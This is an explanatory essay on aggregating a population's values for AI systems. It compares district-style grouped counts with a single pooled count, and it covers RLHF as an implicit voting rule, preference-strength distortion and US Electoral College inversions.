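# Counting a nation's values for AI by district or in a single pool

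## The choice between districts and a single pool

Social choice is the derivation of one collective decision from many people's differing values or preferences. Elections are its most familiar form. Some researchers propose using the same principle to build AI systems that take their values from a whole population, not only from the company that built them. Designers of such systems must choose between counting by district and counting in a single pool, as drafters of electoral laws have long had to do. In a district system, voters are divided into groups, each group reaches its own result, and officials add up the results. In a national popular vote, officials count all ballots in one total. The two methods can produce opposite winners from the same ballots. Most of the theory and long-run data on this difference come from research on elections, while the tests on models come from research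 on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

### What it means for an AI system to follow a population

An AI system follows a population's combined values when its behaviour in a disputed case depends on a calculation over many people's views. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. An "aggregationist" system collects people's ethical preferences and combines them in real time. In a "democratic" arrangement, people choose principles beforehand through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and the system applies them. The choice between districts and a single pool arises in both, because a real-time system can average preferences within groups before combining them, and a vote on principles can be counted country by country.

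In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined three reasons for basing an AI's ethics on the combined views of society. The first is procedural: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers have no special right to impose their own ethics. The second is abstention, where designers would rather leave ethical questions to society than work through them. The third is the hope that a group will judge better than an individual. Baum points out that this last reason needs a standard of "better", which the group cannot supply without circular reasoning. He rejects the argument from abstention outright. He thinks the procedural argument holds only in a weakened form, because a society has many aggregate views rather than one, and which of them emerges depends on three decisions that the designer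 makes.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Standing is the decision about who counts. Baum uses the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. They gain from speed, while everyone else bears the pollution and has no say. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the human population was under 15 when Baum wrote, and excluding them would skew the result on questions where the young and the old differ.

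Measurement is the decision about how to find out what each person values. A designer can ask people, watch what they do, or try to work out what they would think after long reflection, and these methods can give different answers. A car learning from an environmentalist who drives fast would learn different values from a questionnaire than from the person's driving. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. He attributes much of that range to differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

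After collecting people's values, the designer has to decide how to combine them, a step called aggregation. Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner even with three people. If one ranks three options P, Q, R, another Q, R, P and the third R, P, Q, then a majority prefers P to Q, a majority prefers Q to R, and a majority prefers R to P. Counting how strongly people hold their preferences could break this cycle, but that requires a way to compare strength between people. A designer who doesn't choose an aggregation rule still ends up with one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so its most persistent users had more say than others, and they taught it to use vulgar language. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

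If a designer asks people to vote on whether the AI system should count them by district, someone must first decide who takes part, how to word the question, and whether to count this vote by district. A further vote on those points would raise them all again. Baum gives a historical parallel from the United States and other countries, where women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A population can revise its rules later, but it does so through a procedure that somebody set up at the start. Gabriel agrees that social choice processes seem unable to settle these questions about standing, measurement and aggregation.

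### The question as Baum posed it

The 2020 paper already treats clustering people into groups as a problem of aggregation. When a system sorts voters into districts, the outcome can depend heavily on where the lines run, which allows gerrymandering, the drawing of group boundaries to favour a party. Grouping voters also explains how Al Gore in 2000 and Hillary Clinton in 2016 could receive more votes than their opponents and still lose the US presidency in the Electoral College. A designer might therefore want a strict rule of one individual, one vote, but Baum warns that such a rule can expose minorities to a "tyranny of the majority". The framers of the US Constitution gave every state two senators, whatever its population, to protect small states' interests.

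In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) says that designers should consider whether to divide people into sub-groups, as legislative districts do, or to combine everyone's values at once, as in a national popular vote. He raises this choice after a remark on partisan fairness, the principle that aggregation should not systematically favour one party or one set of values. He does not say which option is better before moving on to governance.

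Baum explains that the choice matters because several designs are ethically defensible, so a designer can work out which one will deliver the result they already want, adopt it, and then defend it on principle. He counts this as manipulation, his term for any action that shifts the collective result towards what the person acting wants. The respectable arguments for both districts and a national vote do not prevent this manipulation, and they give the designer a way to hide it.

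### Pooled and grouped counts

A pooled count enters every person's input directly into one total. In a grouped count, each group first reaches a verdict, and the designer's rule then combines the verdicts. Each verdict represents all of the group's members, regardless of the size of the majority behind it.

A group can be any set of people whom the designer counts together at the first stage: the residents of a district, the citizens of a country, women over 60, or people who gave similar answers to a survey. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, write that a developer could fix the groups in advance, for instance by country, or collect everyone's feedback first and form groups from it. They have in mind a separate AI system for each group, but they note that a national government may want one system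 for all its citizens, and that several systems with different goals may conflict. A grouped count is for cases where the groups stay distinct but must share one answer.

Suppose 25 people are choosing an AI system's default answer to a disputed question, and 15 want answer X while 10 want answer Y. People who want the same answer form a value bloc, which corresponds to a party in an election. A pooled count selects X by 15 to 10. A district count divides the same people into five groups of five, takes the majority answer in each group, and gives each group's answer equal weight. People can be assigned to groups in many ways, and this example uses three.

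| | X-supporters in each group | Groups for X | Groups for Y | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 0 | X |
| Map B | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | X |
| Map C | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | Y |

All three maps count the same people, with the same values measured in the same way, and divide them into five groups of equal size. Only the boundaries differ. The Y bloc makes up 40 per cent of the people. It wins no groups in Map A, two in Map B, which matches its share, and a majority in Map C, even though it is the smaller bloc.

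In Map C, nine of the fifteen X-supporters are in the first two groups, where six would have been enough to win both. The other six are split evenly among the last three groups, and X loses each of those 3 to 2. Y's nine supporters in those three groups are therefore enough to win overall. This is an inversion, in which a grouped count selects the option that loses the pooled count. The result is fragile, since X would win overall if one person in any of the last three groups switched from Y to X.

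Maps A and B select the same answer, so they are equivalent for a system that must always give one default. Their results would differ if the designer let the system vary its answers in proportion to the number of groups each answer won. Y would then appear in none of the replies under Map A, 40 per cent under Map B and 60 per cent under Map C.

### How language models already combine people's judgements

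Companies fit language models to human judgements mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer starts with a model trained on a large body of text to produce more text. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and human evaluators mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores responses by predicting how desirable people would find them, including responses that nobody has rated. The developer then trains the language model through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to favour responses that earn high scores. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

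The reward model estimates a shared judgement when the evaluators broadly agree, but when they disagree it has to trade their judgements off against each other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats evaluators as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a common truth. Fitting one score to conflicting judgements therefore fixes the trade-off without anyone stating the rule behind it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes current alignment methods as preference aggregation systems at their core. Standard RLHF is a pooled count, because every comparison enters one calculation and no group's result is calculated separately.

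Suppose all 25 people compare X with Y, and X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the gap between the two scores at the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. In the idealised case, training then multiplies the AI model's original odds of answering X instead of Y by 1.5 to the power β, where β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the AI model began evenly balanced, it answers X 60 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 88 per cent of the time with β at 5. The choice of β can therefore determine how often it gives the minority's answer. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that, under strong optimisation, a small gap in scores can move a large amount of probability.

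### Deliberate social choice in current systems

In 2024 Baum judged that few AI systems were built on social choice and that their builders used them mainly for research. Developers have since taken some steps towards asking the public, but the largest companies' efforts are still far from a binding count.

The most detailed of these is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which good behaviour is a matter of opinion. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of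 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The choice between a pool and groups would matter where participants disagree with one another, but the exercise concentrated on the preferences they shared and left disagreement among participants to future research. OpenAI called the work an early-stage experiment and acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants. The exercise is in effect a consultation, since the public ranks responses and the company decides how to act on the rankings. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is continuing to invest in public feedback of this kind.

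Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, consulted a smaller group. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, commented on the 84-page constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document is not a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed". That September, Microsoft published its own code of conduct, which rejects the idea of AI welfare. Anthropic's constitution leaves Claude's moral status open, so the values a user encounters on this point depend on which company wrote the document.

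Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, objects that the public has little or no oversight of the models the US government is adopting. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens, serving two-year terms, who would choose three constitutions from a field of submissions. Developers could win federal contracts only for models trained on one of the three. The council would give ordinary people an actual decision to make. It is closer to a single pool than to a set of districts, since its members would be drawn from the whole country and deliberate as one body. Frazier offers the proposal only as a sketch.

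## Counting everyone in a single pool

To run a pooled count, a designer chooses whom to ask, collects their judgements, decides how much weight to give each person's judgements, and combines them all under one rule. Each step can change the result, and in current AI training some happen without anyone openly choosing them.

### From a population to a set of judgements

A developer can rarely ask everyone an AI system will affect, so the pool is usually a sample. Conitzer and colleagues suggest picking a representative group the way organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They note that up to 2024, researchers had mostly recruited evaluators through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk or through purpose-built websites.

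How many judgements a designer needs is a statistical question. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats each judgement as one randomly drawn person's answer to one randomly drawn yes-or-no question. With high probability, a majority vote on the sample comes close to the best result for the whole population once the number of judgements n satisfies

n ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

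Here ε is the error the designer will tolerate, δ is the risk of exceeding it, c is a constant, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of answers a model could learn to give. The number of judgements needed does not depend on the size of the population. It does depend on the flexibility of the model, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many judgements. The guarantee requires random sampling, so it does not apply to a website that collects millions of answers from whoever visits it.

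The designer must also decide what to ask. Conitzer and colleagues want questions that people find natural to answer, that reveal something about their values, and that developers can use in training. People find an open text box natural, and their replies reveal their values, but methods at the time could not use those replies directly. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would produce usable data that reveals nothing about values. Most developers ask people to compare two responses. A comparison is quick to make and easy to use, but it records only which response a person prefers, not by how much.

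### The voting rule inside standard RLHF

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a score r(y) and sets the probability that y beats another response y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). To fit the scores, a developer minimises the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all comparisons. If people disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every win rate, so the developer has to accept errors in some win rates to reduce errors in others.

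That trade-off amounts to a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for the idealised case in which the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every response its own score. The fitted scores then rank responses exactly by their Borda scores, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda:

Borda(y) = the average, over randomly drawn rivals y′, of the share of people who prefer y to y′

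The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the average win rate that the scores predict for each response must equal its observed average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The 25 people who split 15 to 10 between answers X and Y can illustrate the rule if the AI model can also give a third answer, Z, a qualified version of both. Suppose the 15 rank the answers X, Z, Y, and the 10 rank them Z, Y, X.

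| Response | Share preferring it to X | Share preferring it to Y | Share preferring it to Z | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 2 |
| Y | 40% | – | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Z | 40% | 100% | – | 0.70 | 1 |

With all three responses sampled equally often, RLHF gives Z the highest score, although 15 of the 25 people prefer X to Z. Z's fitted score is about 0.30 above X's, which implies that Z would win 58 per cent of direct comparisons between them, but it actually wins 40 per cent. Z leads because everyone prefers it to Y, which nobody ranks first. If the developer never sampled Y, X would score highest. If X and Z are sampled equally often, Z leads only when Y makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Halpern and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which several rewordings of one answer can change the scores of the others.

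Before fitting the reward model, many developers reduce the judgements on each pair of responses to a single label, the majority's choice, and treat the dissent as noise. Fitting the model to these labels changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. X, the majority's favourite, then comes first instead of the compromise.

Borda scoring favours responses that are widely acceptable, even to people who would have preferred something else. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Neither rule is the neutral way to run a pool. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant runoff and a method called ranked pairs each pick a different winner from the same rankings.

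### One person, one vote or one contribution, one vote

The standard loss weights every comparison equally, so a person who supplies 40 comparisons has ten times the influence of a person who supplies four. Suppose the 15 X-supporters each compare X with Y four times, and the 10 Y-supporters each do so eight times. Y wins by 80 comparisons to 60, even though most people in the pool prefer X.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to be obscene, learned in this way, so a vocal minority had more influence than its numbers justified. Baum writes that Microsoft then faced the question of how to give a more suitable mix of people a say.

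A developer can give each person one vote by asking everyone for the same number of judgements, or by dividing the weight of each judgement by the number its author gave. If ten accounts out of 1,000 send half the messages, dividing the weights reduces their combined share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. To do this, the developer must know which messages came from the same person, which is difficult with anonymous accounts. Dividing the weights also doesn't add the views of people who never wrote to the chatbot.

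Unequal weight is sometimes deliberate. In his 2024 paper, Baum contrasts elections with markets, which he also counts as a form of social choice. In markets, people "vote with dollars", so those with more money count for more. A designer who weights an AI system's users by how much they use or pay for it has adopted something closer to a market than to an election.

### An early system built on 1.3 million voters

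The best-known attempt at a pooled count of moral judgements used data from Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied in number, age, sex, occupation, species and whether they were crossing legally, and each session had 13 dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) turned 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, into a system that could decide new cases.

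The researchers first fitted a model to each voter, consisting of a list of weights that show how much each of 23 features affected that person's choices. They then averaged the 1.3 million lists into one. When the car faces a dilemma, the system scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Each voter's list counts once in the average, however many dilemmas they answered, so this method is much closer to one person, one vote than standard RLHF. Voters' influence is still not quite equal, because people who answer more consistently get larger weights and move the average further.

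Averaging first also removes the choice between voting rules. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the Borda count, Copeland and most other common rules agree on a winner. But they agree because the model replaces the electorate with a single averaged preference plus random noise, so the split over X, Y and Z on which Borda and Copeland disagree cannot occur.

In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual voter models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how much accuracy averaging loses, not how often the system agrees with the public, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose in those cases. The individual models were also weak. Real voters had supplied about 14 comparisons each, while in a simulation with 20 artificial voters, 30 comparisons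 per voter recovered the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4 per cent.

A later project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, instead asked only a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff how to allocate donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. A small pool of well-informed people thus gave better measurements than a very large pool of passers-by, but the project counted the views of a much narrower group.

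*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a more basic complaint. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind Moral Machine, had said the project was meant only to describe what people prefer. He and two of his co-authors then joined the proposal to make decisions from the same data. Visitors' choices in an online dilemma are evidence of their preferences, but we need a further argument to show that a car should act on them.

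### The argument for pooling

Supporters of a single pool can appeal to equal influence, since where people live, or whom they resemble, has no effect on how much their judgement counts. For a choice between two options, a theorem gives this idea a precise form. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only decision rule that always returns a result, possibly a tie, and meets three conditions:

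- Anonymity: if two people exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone's ballots for X become ballots for Y and the reverse, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if X is tied or winning and one person moves towards X, X wins.

Anonymity means the result can depend only on how many people support each option. If the numbers are equal, swapping X and Y leaves the totals unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If one person who had abstained now supports X, positive responsiveness makes X the winner, and more support for X cannot change that. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

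A district count fails the anonymity condition. In the map where the 15 X-supporters are spread 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 over five groups, Y wins three groups to two. If one X-supporter in the first group exchanges ballots with one Y-supporter in the third, the spread becomes 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and X wins. The pool still contains 15 ballots for X and 10 for Y, so X wins a pooled count both times.

The example also shows the practical attraction of pooling: there are no internal boundaries to gerrymander. But someone still has to set the outer boundary by deciding whether the pool contains a product's users, a country's citizens or everyone the system affects, and that decision can change the result, just as drawing district lines can.

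May's theorem is also limited to two options, but a language model can give countless responses. The best-known result for three or more options is Kenneth Arrow's. He asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. As Conitzer and colleagues recount, he proved that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails. If a designer gives up the last condition, a third option can affect the contest between two others, as Y does with X and Z.

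### The minority that loses every time

People can have equal influence on each decision and still get very unequal results over many decisions. If the same 15 people disagree with the same 10 on 20 questions, majority rule gives the 15 their answer every time, and each vote satisfies May's conditions. Critics call this the "tyranny of the majority". A model that gives varied answers reduces the effect, but with strong optimisation even a 60–40 split can leave the minority's answer in only a small share of replies.

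The risk depends partly on the rule. In the example with three responses, majority labels select X, the minority's last choice, while Borda scoring selects Z, the minority's first choice and the majority's second. A developer who worries about permanent minorities therefore has a reason to keep dissenting judgements in the data, even if no one is divided into groups.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the harm directly. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise responses of 20 to 35 words, another detailed ones of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal ones of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time and made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. The researchers fitted one reward model to the pooled data, then sorted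 the comparisons into three clusters by computer and fitted a separate reward model to each.

The pooled model predicted 46.9 per cent of held-out choices correctly. Its accuracy was 56.2 per cent for the group it served best and 41.2 and 40.3 per cent for the other two. With separate models, overall accuracy rose to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

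Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets majorities dominate minorities, but their experiment cannot show this because all three groups were the same size. The results nonetheless label one group the "majority". The pooled model also did worse than chance, which suggests that it had learned little that applied to new raters. The test set was small, with a quarter of the raters (about 15) and 240 comparisons, and the researchers trained no language model on the scores. The experiment does illustrate that one score cannot satisfy people who want opposite things from the same prompt. Testing whether smaller groups do worse under pooling would require groups of different sizes, and preferably real people.

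### Shifting coalitions and protected rights

One reply to the objection is that minorities are seldom permanent. Suppose each of 20 questions splits the population 60 to 40, and a person's side on one question is unrelated to their side on the others. Everyone can then expect to win about 12 of the 20, and the chance that a given person loses all of them is 0.4 to the power 20, about one in 91 million. Most populations fall between this case and the one with fixed blocs. A religious community, for instance, may agree on questions about family, sex and death but disagree about how long an answer should be.

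A developer can tell which case applies by checking whether the same people keep losing. This requires records that link each person's judgements across questions. Even a very large dataset cannot reveal a permanent minority if it contains only one anonymous comparison per person.

The other familiar protection is to keep some matters out of the vote. In their design for cars, Noothigattu and colleagues use the vote only after every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and if the law does not dictate a choice. A developer could also rule out certain responses about a minority, whatever the evaluators prefer. Such limits protect people even if they lose every vote, but they have to be set outside the vote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot replace moral commitments and only moves them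 elsewhere, often out of sight. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.) On their view, a designer who adds protected rights is openly making a kind of judgement that every pooled system already contains.

Designers can also give small groups extra weight or train the model for the worst-off group, but both remedies require dividing people into groups, which a single pool was meant to avoid.

### Strength of preference

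The last reply is that a minority should sometimes win because it cares more. Suppose each of the 15 X-supporters values X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while each of the 10 Y-supporters values Y at 0.9 and X at 0. The average value, or utility, is 0.12 for X and 0.36 for Y. Y would win if the pool added up these values, but X wins if it counts supporters.

Comparisons can incidentally carry some information about how strongly people care, because people who barely care tend to answer less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) base their analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment* on this idea. In their model, a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x over y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how reliably choices follow utilities. When s is 5, the X-supporters pick X only 73 per cent of the time, while the Y-supporters pick Y 99 per cent of the time, so Y wins 56 per cent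 of all comparisons. When s is 20, both sides are almost perfectly consistent, and X wins 59 per cent. Because the answers are more reliable, they no longer reveal the difference in strength, and RLHF would choose X, the response with a third of the available utility.

Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best option and that of the option a method selects. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They proved that if each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

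(s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.5 when s is 5 and about 10 when s is 20. Collecting more people's comparisons does not lower it.

The proof uses a population in which all responses look tied. With s at 5, 1 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 99 per cent value the special response at 0 and every other response at about 0.004. The small group's strong preference cancels out the large group's weak one, so every response wins half its comparisons. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. If developers could put the same comparison to each person many times and get a fresh answer each time, they could estimate everyone's utilities and avoid the loss. The loss therefore comes from what developers measure as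 well as how they combine the judgements.

Some pooled methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, without fitting scores. Among X, Y and Z, it would always choose X, because X beats both of the others. The table gives the guarantees that Gölz and colleagues derived for large s.

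| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about s and about s²/4 | can grow exponentially with s |
| NLHF | about s/2 | about s/2 |

RLHF's exponential figure comes from a case with three responses. Most people love response C and slightly like A, while a tiny minority wants only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the reward model learns how A and B each compare with C but little about how they compare with each other. The minority's strong preference for B over C then counts for more than the majority's slight liking for A, and B receives a higher score than A. C would be the best answer, but the original model almost never produces it, and the limit on drift stops training from making it much more likely. Training therefore pushes the model towards B, which hardly anyone wants.

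That case depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the original model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. All their bounds are for worst cases, and results may be much better for ordinary populations.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion on human data, though for NLHF rather than RLHF. They took people's ratings of four coffees, trained on one simulated comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to measure how well each group of drinkers fared. For the group that the pooled method served worst, distortion averaged 1.28, so its members got roughly 78 per cent of the satisfaction that the best single choice for their group would have given them. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced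 the figure to 1.08, but a system that must give everyone the same answer cannot use it.

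## What changes when groups are counted first

The second stage of a grouped count works with less information than a pooled count. In a group of five people choosing between X and Y, X can have anywhere from zero to five supporters, but the group reports only which answer won. Five such groups can produce 7,776 different sets of totals, which reduce to 32 sets of winners.

Counting groups first discards each group's margin. A group that splits 3 to 2 for X counts the same as one that supports X unanimously, so a bloc with narrow majorities in enough groups can beat a larger one.

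### The smallest share that can win

With two options and groups of equal size and weight, the smallest bloc that can win has a bare majority in a bare majority of the groups and no supporters elsewhere. With five groups of five, that means three supporters in each of three groups, or 9 of the 25 people (36 per cent). In the earlier map where answer Y won, it had 10 supporters, one more than the minimum.

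For an odd number of groups g, each with an odd number of people s, the smallest winning share is

[(g + 1)/2 · (s + 1)/2] / (g · s) = ¼ · (1 + 1/g) · (1 + 1/s)

| Groups | People in each | Smallest winning bloc | Share of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| 11 | 11 | 36 of 121 | 29.8% |
| 101 | 101 | 2,601 of 10,201 | 25.5% |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 251,001 of 1,002,001 | 25.05% |

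The smallest share of people that can win approaches one quarter without reaching it, because a bloc needs slightly more than half of the people in slightly more than half of the groups. A bloc with almost three quarters of the people can therefore lose.

Each further level of grouping halves the lower limit on the share of people who can decide the outcome. If towns vote, countries count their towns' verdicts, and a global body counts the countries' verdicts, the limit falls to one eighth. With five people in each town, five towns in each country and five countries, 27 of the 125 people (21.6 per cent) can decide the outcome.

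### How often inversions occur in theory

Supporters must be arranged very precisely to reach the one-quarter limit, but milder inversions require much less precision. Social choice researchers, who also call an inversion the referendum paradox, have calculated its probability under several assumptions about how people vote.

*The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) considers two candidates and districts of equal population in which everyone votes. With three districts, an inversion occurs when one candidate wins two but loses the third by enough to lose the overall vote. This can happen in six ways, since either candidate can win two districts and any of the three can be the one they lose.

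In the simplest calculation, a candidate's share of the vote in each of three districts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, whatever happens in the others. Suppose candidate A wins two districts, exceeding half the vote by a and b, and candidate B wins the third, exceeding half by c. Each amount can be at most ½, and B wins the overall vote if c is greater than a + b. The combinations that satisfy this fill a pyramid with a volume of (½)³/6, or 1/48, inside a cube of volume 1 that represents all possible results. Multiplying by six, because either candidate could win the overall vote while carrying only one of the three districts, gives a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, that the overall winner loses most districts. This figure is for very large districts, and it falls to 11.1 per cent with only five voters in each.

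In a different model, every voter tosses a fair coin. The probability of an inversion is then 16.2 per cent with three large districts and rises to about 20.5 per cent as the number of districts grows. These figures describe elections that are almost tied, because with a million voters the overall result is typically within about a tenth of a percentage point of an even split. Feix and colleagues found that inversions are less likely when one candidate has a clear national lead, and that adding districts then reduces their probability further.

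In *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion*, De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018) studied a population in which every voter in every district has the same probability of favouring a given candidate, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If it is 0.55, large districts will almost all favour the same candidate, and an inversion is possible only if the probability is very close to 0.5. For three districts of n voters each, they calculated that the chance of an inversion is about 0.13/√n, or 0.13 per cent for districts of 10,000. They could not prove that rate, but they report a proof by Kazuya Kikuchi that the chance of an inversion tends to zero as the number of voters grows, for any number of districts of any relative size.

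| Assumption about voters | Three large districts | Many large districts |
|---|---|---|
| Each district has its own lean | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Every voter tosses a coin | 16.2% | about 20.5% |
| All districts share one lean | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The 16.7 per cent comes from Kenneth May, who worked it out in 1948, four years before his theorem on majority rule.

None of these models describes a real electorate, but comparing them helps a designer decide how to form groups. If a developer assigns people to large groups at random, the groups will have similar leans, and their verdicts will nearly always match the pooled count unless opinion is almost evenly split. Groups based on country, religion or similar survey answers will often have different leans, which makes inversions more likely. A designer is also most likely to want these groups, because random groups don't represent a minority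 as a distinct group.

### Inversions in US presidential elections

The US Electoral College provides the longest record of a grouped count for a single office. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and all but two states now give all their electors to the candidate who wins the state. The winner of the popular vote has lost in about 8 per cent of elections over two centuries. With so few elections, it is hard to tell from this record alone whether such inversions are accidents or a regular result of the system.

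In *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019) simulated elections that could have happened. In their models, a party's share of the vote in a state is its usual share there plus random swings. One swing affects the whole country, another affects only that state, and some models add swings shared by similar states, such as those in the same region. The researchers fitted the models to results from 1836 to 1852, 1872 to 1888, and recent decades up to 2016, then ran 100,000 simulated elections with each model. They tried hundreds of models because too few elections have taken place to show clearly which model is right.

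When the popular vote was within one percentage point, its winner lost the presidency in about 40 per cent of simulated elections. Within two points, the figure was about 30 per cent. In the basic model of recent elections, a Democrat who won the popular vote by three points still lost the presidency 16 per cent of the time. The journal version, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2022), also gives the 40 per cent figure and calls it remarkably stable across historical periods, even though the eligible voters, states and parties changed.

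The models differ on how often close elections occur, so they give no firm estimate of how often inversions happen overall. Six of the 48 elections from 1828 to 2016 had a margin of less than one point, and two of those were inversions.

The Electoral College also treated the parties unequally. In recent decades, a Republican who narrowly lost the popular vote had about a 65 per cent chance of becoming president, compared with about 35 per cent for a Democrat. One reason is that Democrats have tended to win large states by wide margins and lose them by narrow ones. Another is that small states have extra electors. When Geruso and colleagues removed the two electors that each state has for its senators, the gap between the parties narrowed, but the probability of an inversion when the popular vote was within one point fell only from 43 to 42 per cent. Dividing each state's electors in proportion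 to its vote made inversions much rarer overall, but helped little in very close elections.

In 2000, Al Gore received 543,895 more votes nationally than George W. Bush, but Bush won Florida by 537 votes and took all its electors. This gave him 271 electors, one more than he needed, so Florida decided the election. Geruso and colleagues fitted a model without the 2000 results and gave it only the two main parties' split of the national vote, 50.3 to 49.7 per cent. Under the model, an inversion, in which the winner of the national vote loses the election, was more likely than not.

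In 2016, Hillary Clinton received 65.9 million votes and Donald Trump 63.0 million, according to *Independent Relationship of Changes in Death Rates*, a study of mortality and voting. Trump still won by 77 electors. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* puts his margins at 0.22 per cent in Michigan, 0.72 per cent in Pennsylvania and 0.76 per cent in Wisconsin. Those states together had 46 electors, so if Clinton had won all three, she would have finished 15 electors ahead.

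Inversions happen in other systems too. In the United Kingdom's 1951 election, Labour won 48.7 per cent of the vote and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0 per cent and 321 seats. Feix and colleagues also found a much wider gap in the area around the French city of Caen, where left-wing parties in 2001 won 54.3 per cent of the vote across 18 towns but only 26 of the 70 seats on the joint council. The right won Caen itself by about 20,000 votes to 14,600 and took all 26 of its seats.

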